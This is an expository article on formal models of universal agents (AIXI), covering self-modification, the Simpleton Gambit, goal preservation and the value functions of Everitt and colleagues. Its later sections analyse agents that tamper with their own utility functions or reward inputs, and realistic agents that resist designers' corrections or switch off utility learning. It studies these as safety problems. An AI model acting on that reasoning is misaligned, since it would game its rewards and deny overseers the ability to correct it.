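# Self-modification, mortality, delusion and survival in formal models of universal intelligent agents

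## The standard model of a universal agent outside its environment

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies what a perfectly rational agent would do if it had unlimited computing power and knew nothing about the world in advance, except that some computer program could generate it. The theory centers on AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition requires a sum over infinitely many programs. Theorists use it as an ideal to find out what limits remain when speed and memory are unlimited. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

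Hutter's agent stands outside the world it acts on. Starting in 2011, Laurent Orseau, Mark Ring and others asked how such agents would behave if they could rewrite themselves or fake their own inputs, or if the world could alter their memories or destroy them. They kept most of Hutter's formalism, so readers need to know how his original model works to understand their results.

### Actions, observations and programs

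At each step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$. The sequence so far, $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots$, is the history $h$, and $|h|$ is the number of steps in it. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. For agents that pursue reward, each observation consists of a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 and everything else the agent perceives, such as a camera image.

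Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share one tape for actions and another for observations, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. This model contains almost all the assumptions that Orseau and Ring later questioned.

Much of the usual theory of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) assumes that states of the world recur, so that an agent can try one action, return to the same state and try another. Hutter does not assume this. He treats the complete history as the state, and because the history always grows, no state occurs twice.

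In this theory, an environment is a program $q$ that takes actions as input and prints observations. It is consistent with a history $h$ if, given the actions in $h$, it prints exactly the observations in $h$. $Q_h$ is the set of all programs consistent with $h$. Before the first step, $Q_h$ contains every candidate program. The agent learns only by eliminating, after each new observation, the programs that would have printed something different.

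To turn a set of surviving programs into predictions, the agent needs a prior $\rho$, which gives each program a weight $\rho(q)$ before any evidence comes in. The weight of a history is the total weight of the programs that survive it:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \in Q_h} \rho(q)$$

The probability that observation $o$ follows action $a$, written $\rho(o \mid ha)$, is then the share of this surviving weight that belongs to programs that would output $o$ after $a$. The programs can be deterministic, because uncertainty about which one is true already produces probabilities, and a mixture of deterministic programs can imitate an environment that behaves randomly.

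### A prior that favours short programs

Hutter took his prior from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. It rests on a measure of simplicity now known as Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can run any program. The complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

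A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A list of a million random coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. Changing the machine $U$ changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, though that constant can be large. No algorithm can compute $K$ exactly. An algorithm can only approximate it from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs.

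The universal prior gives a program of length $|q|$ the weight $2^{-|q|}$. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and every further bit halves the weight. Summing over the programs consistent with a history gives the universal mixture:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}$$

This is Occam's razor with numbers attached. Long programs keep some weight, so the evidence can still vindicate them, but they start far behind.

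Solomonoff proved that the scheme works for prediction. Suppose that a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, and let the error at each step be the difference between the probability that $\xi$ assigns to the next bit and the true probability under $\mu$. The expected squared errors over all time add up to at most about $0.35 \cdot K(\mu)$, plus a constant. If the true distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe, then (leaving the constant aside) the predictions can be off by 0.1 or more on only about 35,000 occasions in expectation, however long the sequence runs. Hutter extended the convergence result to agents that act, but it guarantees that predictions become accurate only for the actions that the agent actually takes.

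### How the agent chooses

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper of 2011, put the decision rule into three short equations that cover AIXI and several relatives. At step $t$, with history $h$, the agent takes the action of highest value:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; v_t(ha)$$

The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow, each counting in proportion to its probability:

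$$v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\; v_t(hao)$$

And the value of a history that ends in an observation is the utility of that moment plus the value of the best action available next:

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\; u(h) + \max_a \; v_t(ha)$$

Here $u$ is the utility function, which assigns a number to a history and so defines what the agent maximises. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ is the weight that an agent deciding at step $t$ gives to utility at a later step $k$. Each value depends on the values at the next step, so the calculation forms a tree that alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over observations. If the weights drop to zero after some step, the tree ends there.

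AIXI is the case where the prior is $\xi$, the utility is the latest reward, and the weight is 1 for a fixed stretch of future steps. By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward under $\xi$, and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is based on this same expected reward. The agent has to look ahead because rewards can be delayed. In Hutter's example of chess with a reward only for winning, an agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

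For example, suppose the agent considers only two programs, each describing a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.4 under both programs. The right lever always gives 0 under program A and 1 under program B. Program A is 3 bits long and B is 4, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, and A has two thirds of the total weight. The agent counts the rewards of the next two steps equally and ignores later ones.

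If the agent pulls the left lever first, it receives 0.4 and rules out neither program, because both predicted 0.4. At the second step, the left lever is still worth 0.4, and the right lever is worth 1/3 because it has a one-third chance of giving a reward of 1. The best plan that starts with the left lever is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

If the agent pulls the right lever first, the payout is 1 with probability 1/3. This rules out program A, so the agent pulls the same lever again, for a total of 2. With probability 2/3 the payout is 0, which rules out program B, so the agent switches to the left lever, for a total of 0.4. The average total is (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 0.93.

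So the agent pulls the right lever. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare 0.4 with 1/3, pull the left lever, learn nothing and keep pulling it forever. The equations contain no separate instruction to explore. The agent explores exactly when it expects the information to gain it more reward within the horizon than it gives up by exploring.

### Probabilities that sum to less than one

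The lever example hides a defect of the universal prior. When one adds up the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to all possible next observations, the total can fall short of 1. Such an assignment is a semimeasure. Formally, a semimeasure $\nu$ gives each finite string $x$ a number $\nu(x) \geq 0$, at most 1 for the empty string, such that

$$\nu(x) \;\geq\; \sum_y \nu(xy)$$

where $y$ runs over the single symbols that could come next. An ordinary probability measure has an equals sign there. For environments, which respond to actions, the same condition applies to the observations for every choice of actions.

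*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example that assigns probabilities to bit strings. The empty string gets 1, and every string of length $n \geq 1$ gets $2^{-(n+1)}$. Strings that begin with 0 and strings that begin with 1 therefore get 1/4 each, which leaves half of the probability unassigned. No more probability is lost after the first bit. For example, 00 and 01 get 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 assigned to 0.

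In the universal prior, the missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. A program might print three observations and then compute forever without printing a fourth. Its weight counts towards $\xi(h)$ because the program is consistent with the three-step history, but it does not count towards the probability of any continuation.

These programs can't be removed from the list at the start because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print another symbol, either. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, this means no algorithm can separate the programs that define full probability measures from the rest.

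A mathematician could still define a prior over the well-behaved programs alone without being able to list them, but nobody could then approximate it from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights as the outputs arrive. The universal mixture can be approximated this way, which makes it lower semicomputable. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) state in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the halting problem rules out any lower semicomputable measure that is universal for the computable measures. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1 also gives up lower semicomputability. Most authors accept probabilities that sum to less than 1. The shortfall at a given step is called the measure loss, and Martin and colleagues interpret it as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

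Many later papers also write $\xi$ as a weighted average of all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu$, with weights such as $2^{-K(\nu)}$. This agrees with the sum over programs up to a constant factor.

### Four agents

An agent could maximise something other than reward. Ring and Orseau keep the three equations but change the utility and horizon functions, which gives four agents to compare. For each agent, $t$ is the step at which it decides, $k$ is the future step it is evaluating, and $m$ is a constant.

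| Agent | Utility at step $k$ | Weight $w(t,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward $r_k$ | 1 if $k-t \leq m$, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations satisfy a fixed goal at step $k$, otherwise 0; the goal pays out at most once | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted $o_k$ correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 if $k-t \leq m$, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 if $k-t = m$, otherwise 0 |

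The goal-seeking agent's weights halve with every step, so it prefers to get there soon. The prediction-seeking agent forecasts whichever observation $\rho$ makes most probable. The knowledge-seeking agent has the least familiar utility. Since $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs still standing, making it small means refuting as many as possible, and the agent looks for observations that it cannot predict. (Strictly, $-\rho(h)$ lies outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau prescribe for utilities. Adding 1 repairs that, and changes no decision as long as the probabilities sum to one.)

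In the lever example, the reinforcement-learning agent with a two-step horizon pulls the right lever, as calculated. A goal-seeking agent whose goal is to see a payout of 1 also pulls the right lever immediately, because its chance of success is 1/3 now and waiting a step would halve the weight. The prediction-seeking agent pulls the left lever, because it is certain to predict both payouts correctly there, whereas any plan that includes a first try of the right lever yields only 1.67 correct predictions on average. It therefore never has a reason to pull the right lever. A knowledge-seeking agent that considers only the next step ($m=0$) pulls the right lever, because this reduces the surviving weight to 0.10 on average, while pulling the left lever leaves it at 3/16, or 0.19.

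With $m=1$, the knowledge-seeking agent's horizon function counts only its state of knowledge two pulls from now, so testing the right lever first and testing it second have equal value. A fixed alphabetical rule breaks the tie. If the rule favours the left lever, the agent plans to test the right lever on the next pull, but it makes the same plan again at every step and never runs the test. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a knowledge-seeking agent whose horizon function spreads its weight over the whole future. Because every step has positive weight, gaining knowledge earlier counts for more, and the tie disappears.

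Wyeth and Hutter comment that the 2011 framework suggests a wide class of utility functions but does not develop it rigorously. In their own 2025 version, they prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function.

### Knowing the environment and learning it

Each of the four agents has an informed counterpart that knows the true environment from the start. Let $\mu$ put all its weight on the true program. Ring and Orseau define the informed agent by replacing $\rho$ with $\mu$ only in the averaging equation. The informed prediction-seeking agent therefore knows what will happen but still has to make its forecasts with $\rho$, and the informed knowledge-seeking agent still measures its success by $\rho(h)$. If $\mu$ replaced $\rho$ there too, the prediction-seeking agent would make no errors and the knowledge-seeking agent would have nothing to learn. In Hutter's terminology,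 the informed reward-maximiser is AIμ. AIξ learns using a mixture over some class of environments, and AIXI is the special case with the universal prior.

In the lever example, the learning agent collects less than the informed reinforcement-learning agent only by the reward it loses on one test pull. If program A is true, the informed agent pulls left twice and collects 0.8, while the learning agent pulls the wrong lever first and collects 0.4. If B is true, both collect 2.

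Ring and Orseau often work out what the informed agent would do and then say that they expect the learning agent to behave the same way in the long run. They do not prove this, and it is false in general. Hutter gives a counterexample with two environments and two actions, in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one environment, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever; in the other, the roles are reversed. An informed agent always gets the reward of 1. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to choose blindly, and whichever action it takes, one of the two environments gives it a reward of 0 forever. For AIXI, Hutter proved the weaker result that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

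The example raises a difficulty for a theory of mortal agents, because an agent cannot learn from its own death. A result about an informed agent therefore needs a further argument before it applies to one that learns. Ring and Orseau label most of their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", keeping "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work.

### What the environment cannot touch

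Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. They use the common comparison to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is computing the player. In the equations, this separation amounts to five protections.

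- The agent's code is safe. It applies the same rule for choosing actions at every step, and nothing that happens in the environment can put another rule in its place.
- Its memory is safe. The $h$ in the equations is the true history, complete and unaltered.
- Its inputs are safe. Utility depends on what the agent observes, and the model takes for granted that a high reward or a satisfied goal means what the designer intended, with no device in between that the agent could tamper with.
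- Its computation is free. An infinite calculation finishes between one observation and the next action, on hardware that is no part of the environment.
- The interaction does not end. Hutter sometimes gives the agent a finite lifetime, but he fixes it in advance and no action can shorten it. Only the shortfall in a semimeasure leaves room for an earlier end, and it entered the theory for reasons of computability.

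Orseau and Ring removed these protections in stages. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), they let the agent modify its own code, which the environment could read but not write to. They asked which of the four agents would accept the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of high reward in exchange for becoming a program that always takes the same action. In the companion paper on delusion and survival, they gave the agents a "delusion box", a programmable filter on their observations. The equations did not need to change, because an environment that contains such a box is still a program. Next, in the same paper, they let the environment overwrite the agent's code. This required new equations and made the agents mortal.

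The 2012 paper on memory lets the environment alter the agent's remembered history but not its code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) lets the environment alter both. It also drops the assumption that the agent runs on a computer outside the environment, so the environment itself runs the agent and determines how much computation it gets.

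## Agents that can rewrite their own code or goals

In Orseau and Ring's 2011 model of self-modification, each of the agent's outputs contains an action in the world, such as pulling a lever, and the program that will choose the next output. The agent carries on as before if that program is a copy of its current one, and modifies itself otherwise.

An action is therefore a pair $a = (\check a, c')$, where $\check a$ is the world action and $c'$ is the next program. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the program, so the agent never has to weigh the quality of a decision against the time it takes. The environment can read $c'$ but cannot write to it.

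The change to the equations is small. In the standard model, the value of a history contains the term $\max_a v_t(ha)$, because the same agent will be there at the next step to choose the best action. A self-modifying agent has no such assurance, since $c'$ will make the next choice, well or badly. Its value equation becomes

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|hao|)\,u(hao) + v_t\big(hao\,c'(hao)\big)\,\big]$$

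where $c'(hao)$ is whatever the new program outputs after the longer history. If $c'$ chooses as well as the old program would have, the agent loses nothing. If $c'$ always outputs the same action, the last term is the value of taking that action forever. Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal, because they can turn themselves into programs that no longer optimise their utility function.

Read access lets the environment respond to the program the agent is running as well as to its behaviour. Two agents that take the same actions can therefore face different probabilities of observations if their code differs, which cannot happen in the standard model.

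### The Simpleton Gambit

The Simpleton Gambit tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. It offers the agent a very high reward, more than the agent could get in any other way, for becoming a program that always takes the same action. An environment that reads the agent's code can check that it has made the change. According to the *Simpleton Gambit* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, an agent that maximises utility accepts because accepting yields the most utility.

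In the two-lever machine from the previous section, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.4, and the right lever gives either always 0 (probability 2/3) or always 1 (probability 1/3). Suppose the machine also reads the agent's program, and will give a reward of 1 on every pull once that program is "always pull the left lever". This offer expires unless the agent accepts it immediately. The agent gives equal weight to the rewards from the next ten pulls.

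If a reinforcement-learning agent declines to install the simpleton, its best plan is to try the right lever. With probability 1/3 it collects ten rewards of 1. Otherwise it gets 0 once and then 0.4 nine times, for a total of 3.6. Its expected total is therefore 5.73. If it accepts, it pulls the left lever for 0.4 while installing the simpleton, which then collects nine rewards of 1, for a total of 9.4. The agent therefore accepts, which is the correct choice under its own utility function.

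Since rewards cannot exceed 1, a "very high reward" has to arrive over many steps, and how many are enough depends on the agent's horizon. If the machine gave the bonus for only two pulls and 0.4 afterwards, accepting would be worth 5.2 and the agent would decline. If the machine gave the bonus for nine pulls and nothing ever again, the agent would still accept, because it counts rewards only through the tenth pull.

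LessWrong adds that an agent that wrongly believes it faces the gambit does badly, since it gives up its capacity to act for little in return. Let $p$ be the probability that the offer is genuine, and suppose that a false offer leaves the simpleton with 0.4 per pull. Accepting is then worth $9.4p + 4(1-p)$, which exceeds 5.73 when $p$ is above about 0.32. The agent could test an uncertain lever by pulling it and switching back if it gave no reward. It cannot test the gambit this way, because accepting would make it a program that always pulls the left lever and cannot switch back.

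The other three agents do not value reward for its own sake, so their answers depend on the bargain's other effects. When the offer is certain, the definitions imply the following answers for this machine.

- A goal-seeking agent whose goal is to see a payout of 1 accepts. It pulls the right lever while installing the simpleton, which gives it a 1/3 chance of success now and otherwise certain success one step later at half the weight, for a value of 2/3. Declining is worth 1/3. The goal pays out only once, so the agent has no further use for its abilities afterwards. If its goal depended on later pulls of the right lever, it would decline.
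- The prediction-seeking agent is indifferent. It can already predict every payout of the left lever, and it can predict the bonus equally well. In a noisier world it would accept if life as a simpleton produced more predictable observations.
- The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a bonus it already expects. One pull of the right lever settles everything there is to know about this machine, so it could make that pull, become a simpleton and lose nothing. With five untested levers it would decline, because the simpleton would leave four of them untested.

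The knowledge-seeking agent thus has the strongest general reason to refuse, since in almost any world worth learning about, an agent learns more if it can choose among actions. But it too would accept if the environment offered a simpleton more new information than the agent could gather by acting freely.

### Omohundro's argument for keeping one's goals

An agent that accepts the gambit gives up its abilities in order to satisfy its utility function, but Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect the utility function itself from modification. By a "drive" Omohundro means a tendency that a system of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

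Suppose an agent whose goal is to win chess games could change its goal to collecting stamps. It would have to compare a future in which its successor tries to win at chess with one in which its successor neglects chess for stamps. The agent's goal is still to win at chess when it makes this comparison, so it prefers the first future, even though the stamp collector would be very successful by its own standard.

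Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that will want to change their utility functions. An exception can arise when others can read the agent's code. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only agents that would pay. An agent that would pay serves its present goals better by installing a program that never pays, because it then receives no threat. This has the same structure as the Simpleton Gambit, in which the agent also gains from what others find in its code, apart from anything the code later does.

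### Hibbard's non-modifying policy

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) stated one version of the argument as a proposition and proved it. Hibbard had proposed a type of utility function intended to stop an agent from deceiving itself about the world, and such a function is of little use if the agent replaces it.

In Hibbard's formalism, a self-modifying policy $\pi$ maps each history to a pair: an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will use from then on. Two equations give the value of a policy:

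$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha') \quad \text{where } (a', \pi') = \pi(h)$$

$$v(\pi, ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\; v(\pi, hao)$$

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, replaces the general horizon function $w$, so each step into the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. After every history, the policy $\pi^*$ picks the pair of action and successor with the highest value. If several pairs tie, it picks one that keeps $\pi^*$ in place, if there is one. Hibbard's proposition is that $\pi^*$ always chooses itself as its successor.

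The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history $h$, taking action $a'$ and switching to another policy $\pi'$ is strictly better than every way of keeping $\pi^*$. Then it is better than taking the same action $a'$ and keeping $\pi^*$. Both options give the same probabilities for the next observation, so $\pi'$ must have a higher value than $\pi^*$ after at least one observation. Call the history at that point $h'$. The utility $u(h')$ is the same either way, so the difference must come from what the two policies choose at $h'$. But $\pi^*$ by definition chooses the best available pair of action and next policy at $h'$, so $\pi'$ cannot choose a better one.

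The step about equal probabilities fails if the environment can read the agent's program, so Hibbard excludes read and write access, noting that such access is an issue in Orseau and Ring's model. The proposition therefore does not contradict the Simpleton Gambit result. An agent takes the gambit because the machine gives a simpleton different rewards from those it gives an agent that freely makes the same pulls.

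The constant discount factor also matters, although Hibbard introduces it to keep the equations simple. With a horizon of two steps, the reinforcement-learning agent counts the rewards of steps 1 and 2 when it is at step 1, and those of steps 2 and 3 when it is at step 2. Suppose that at step 2 it will have to choose between an immediate reward of 0.6 and a reward of 1 at step 3. The unmodified agent will wait for the 1. At step 1, however, the agent gives the reward at step 3 no weight, so it gains 0.6 by installing a program that will take the smaller reward instead of waiting.

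This conflict cannot arise with a constant discount factor, because step 3 counts $\gamma$ times as much as step 2 whenever the agent compares them. Of the four agents in the previous section, only the goal-seeking one has a constant discount factor, $\gamma = 1/2$. The other three use a window that moves forward with them, so Hibbard's proposition does not cover them as defined.

Hibbard argues that an agent that never modifies itself can still improve its predictions, because improving predictions is a different operation from self-modification. An agent learns that other beliefs would be more accurate by looking back at its history, since its present beliefs about the future cannot show this. Updating $\rho$ on the history already does this within a single fixed policy.

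Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine would replace its utility function only if it could prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function.

Because of its rule for ties, Hibbard's result shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself, and other optimal policies still might. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the same statement holds even for an agent that has no idea what self-modification would do to it. Ensuring that an agent is safe requires showing that no optimal policy does harm, and they set out to prove a result of this kind.

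### Changing the policy and changing the utility function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-modification. In policy modification, the agent's action is a pair $(\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$, and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ chooses the next action. In utility modification, the action is a pair $(\check a_t, u_{t+1})$, and the agent then chooses optimally for the new utility function $u_{t+1}$.

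These pairs represent any chosen action that alters the agent's future behaviour. For example, a humanoid robot might plug itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, or a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer. Ordinary learning does not count, because it does not require a change of policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the agent's complete history. A learning algorithm may respond differently to the same situation on Monday and on Friday, but its history is longer on Friday, so one fixed policy can produce both responses.

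An agent that can modify its policy cannot choose freely among all possible policies. A policy assigns an action to each history, so if each action included a choice among all policies, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Georg Cantor used the same contradiction to show that a set always has more subsets than members. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose only among policies that have names. The names could be computer programs, which are finite strings of bits, and some policies will lack one. The researchers prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

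Utility modification can only turn an agent into one that optimises some utility function, but in the standard model this hardly restricts its behaviour. Any policy $\pi$, even one that drives a rover into rocks, is optimal for the utility function that is 1 when the latest action is the one $\pi$ would have taken and 0 otherwise. The two kinds of modification can therefore produce the same behaviour, and they differ only for an agent that lets its future utility function affect its present calculations.

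### Three ways to value the future

If an agent's policy and utility function can change, "expected future utility" is ambiguous. It depends on which utility function the agent uses to evaluate future events and which policy it assumes will choose its future actions. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that differ in these two choices.

Let the agent decide at step $t$, and let $a_k$ be an action it is considering for step $k$, now or later. This action includes a choice of $u_{k+1}$ or $\pi_{k+1}$. In each case, the value of a history is the value of the action that the policy takes there, $v_\pi(h) = v_\pi(h\,\pi(h))$. The hedonistic value function is

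$$v^{\mathrm{he}}_\pi(ha_k) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha_k)\,\big[\,u_{k+1}(ha_ko) + \gamma\, v^{\mathrm{he}}_\pi(ha_ko)\,\big]$$

A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, so it aims for high future ratings, whatever utility function produces them.

The ignorant value function uses the current utility function $u_t$ throughout:

$$v^{\mathrm{ig}}_\pi(ha_k) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha_k)\,\big[\,u_t(ha_ko) + \gamma\, v^{\mathrm{ig}}_\pi(ha_ko)\,\big]$$

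It also assumes that the policy $\pi$ will keep choosing the actions, even if $a_k$ has just replaced that policy. Agents designed as if they stood outside their environment, such as AIXI, typically reason this way. An agent could also know that it can modify itself and still be ignorant in this technical sense, because its value function doesn't use that knowledge.

In the realistic value function, one subscript changes:

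$$v^{\mathrm{re}}(ha_k) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha_k)\,\big[\,u_t(ha_ko) + \gamma\, v^{\mathrm{re}}_{\pi_{k+1}}(ha_ko)\,\big]$$

The realistic agent still judges outcomes by its current utility function, but it expects the successor it chooses to take the later actions. Everitt and colleagues classify both Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent and Hibbard's $\pi^*$ as realistic.

They illustrate the differences with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types its moves and receives a description of the board and a reward, which depends on whether its move was legal and on who has won. Its initial utility function $u_1$ is the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but it discovers that a bug makes the interface also accept a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

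Some assumed numbers show how each kind of agent would evaluate this. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, so that a constant utility of 1 is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ in total. Suppose careful play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose its play earns only 0.1 per step. The agent can type one last careful move with the command.

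| Value function | Utility function applied to later steps | Policy assumed to choose later moves | Value of keeping $u_1$ | Value of adopting "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the new one | the present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the present one | the successor | 6 | 1.5 |

Measured by $u_1$, any of the three agents would actually get 1.5 after using the command, with 0.6 from the last careful move and 0.9 from all the careless ones that follow.

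### What each agent does

Everitt and colleagues prove that, after every history, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt the utility function that is always 1, whatever world action it takes at the same time. Each future step then has a utility of 1, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can do better, because no utility function in the model exceeds 1. The agent strictly prefers to make the change unless it was already certain of full utility forever.

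Since the theorem holds for any world action, the agent can behave arbitrarily badly by the standard of its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues fear most that such an agent would come to care only about staying in operation, and would resist anyone who tried to restore that function. They also mention a milder outcome, in which the agent does not mind being shut down, and leave open when each would occur. In their model, a utility of 1 after every history makes all futures equally good, including those in which someone repairs the agent. The agent has a motive to survive only if the model also assigns a utility below 1 to being shut down or changed back.

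Everitt and colleagues prove that ignorant agents are indifferent between successors, provided that their policies, beliefs and utility function do not depend on the record of past modifications. If two policies differ only in the successor they choose after one particular history, the ignorant value function gives both the same value. Both policies take the same world action at that point, so the agent expects the same observations. It then assumes that the policy it is evaluating will continue to act, and the two policies are identical from there on, so the choice of successor does not affect the calculated value.

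The ignorant chess player therefore values both options at 6, and an arbitrary rule for breaking ties could lead it to use the command or leave it alone. It does not prefer an easier utility function. Hibbard's rule, which keeps the present policy in a tie, would protect this agent by luck. A robot that reasons this way might also damage its own circuits while doing something useful, and count the damage as no loss.

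Everitt and colleagues prove, for realistic agents, the result that Hibbard's proposition had left open. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function with utility $u_1$, then at every later step the agent's current policy takes an action that is as good, judged by $u_1$, as the action $\pi_1$ would have taken. This holds whatever the agent has observed, however many times it has modified itself, and however it breaks ties.

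The proof is by induction over time steps. The first action is optimal by assumption. If the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would make a mistake after some observation $o'$, then that successor has a strictly lower value after $o'$ than $\pi_1$ would with the same world action, and at most the same value after every other observation. Because the agent assigns every observation a positive probability, the successor's average value over observations is strictly lower. An agent that is still choosing optimally will therefore not install it, so the next policy also acts optimally.

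Unlike Hibbard's proposition, this theorem allows self-modification. The agent might replace its code with a faster version that behaves in the same way. It might also adopt a successor that would act foolishly in situations the agent will never reach, such as a chess position that can arise only after a move it has already decided against. The theorem does not rule out such a flaw, because it does not lower the agent's utility. The utility function also does not need to penalize self-modification, which is useful because it would be hard to design a penalty that blocked harmful changes but allowed useful ones.

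A lemma in the same paper gives a more intuitive reason why a realistic agent cannot gain by rewriting itself. A chain of programs, each replacing the one before, produces some sequence of world actions for every possible sequence of observations. A single fixed policy could produce the same world actions, and it would earn the same utility if the environment responds only to those actions. The best fixed policy is therefore at least as good as the best chain.

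### Why both conditions are necessary

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the effects of its modifications and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. The ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but does not anticipate the effects of modifying itself, so it may ruin itself by accident.

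Foresight alone does not help either. Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi_{k+1}$ in the hedonistic agent's equation gives it an accurate forecast of its successor's behaviour, but Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem about hedonistic agents still holds. The chess player would then know that it was about to play badly, but it would still type the command because it would also know that it would rate the bad games at 1.

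"Harmless" here refers only to performance measured by expected utility under $u_1$, which Everitt and colleagues assume captures what the designer wants. They acknowledge that a realistic agent performs well by this measure almost by definition, because the measure is the agent's own value function. The theorem also shows that the agent's successors keep choosing well, so the guarantee still holds after the first modification.

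The same result is a problem if $u_1$ is wrong. Designers who notice a mistake in the utility function will want to correct it, but a realistic agent has a reason to resist, since the corrected agent would do worse according to $u_1$. AI safety researchers call willingness to accept such corrections corrigibility. A similar problem arises for agents that are supposed to learn their utility function over time. If the learning works by replacing $u_1$ with later versions, a realistic agent will prefer to switch the learning off and keep $u_1$.

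Self-modification can also reduce exploration. A Bayesian agent may explore too little and remain stuck with a wrong model of the world, so designers sometimes make it take occasional random actions. A random action usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may remove the randomness from its code.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem about realistic agents does not apply to the Simpleton Gambit, for the same reason as Hibbard's proposition. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs about observations depend only on world actions and earlier observations, not on modifications. The proof uses this assumption when it replaces a flawed successor with $\pi_1$ and holds everything else fixed. On the two-lever machine, that replacement would change the payouts. A realistic agent that faces the gambit still calculates correctly and therefore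 chooses to become a simpleton. It loses nothing as measured by $u_1$, but not all its successors would choose as well as $\pi_1$, because the simpleton will pull the left lever even if a better one appears.

Everitt and colleagues call their assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. This seems to understate how strong the assumption is for an agent embedded in its world. People inspect code, copy it and decide whether to trust it, and another agent might do the same before agreeing to cooperate.

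The agent must also know which of its actions modify it, and how. In the model, each action explicitly includes a choice of policy or utility function. The rover that drives into a rock lacks this information unless it has learned how fragile its computer is. Everitt and colleagues propose relaxing this assumption next, by letting an agent learn about the consequences of self-modification as it learns about everything else. The current theorem does not cover an agent that rewrites itself by mistake because its model of itself is wrong.

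The theorem needs probabilities that sum to 1 at every step, so it applies to the universal mixture $\xi$ only after rescaling.

Modification also happens only through actions that the agent chooses. Nobody else edits its code or changes its utility function back, and the environment cannot overwrite the agent, although it can in Orseau and Ring's later models. The theorem does not cover the inputs to the utility function either. A realistic chess player will not replace $u_1$, but it might hack the chess program to report a win after every move. This would maximize the utility function's value while leaving the function itself intact.

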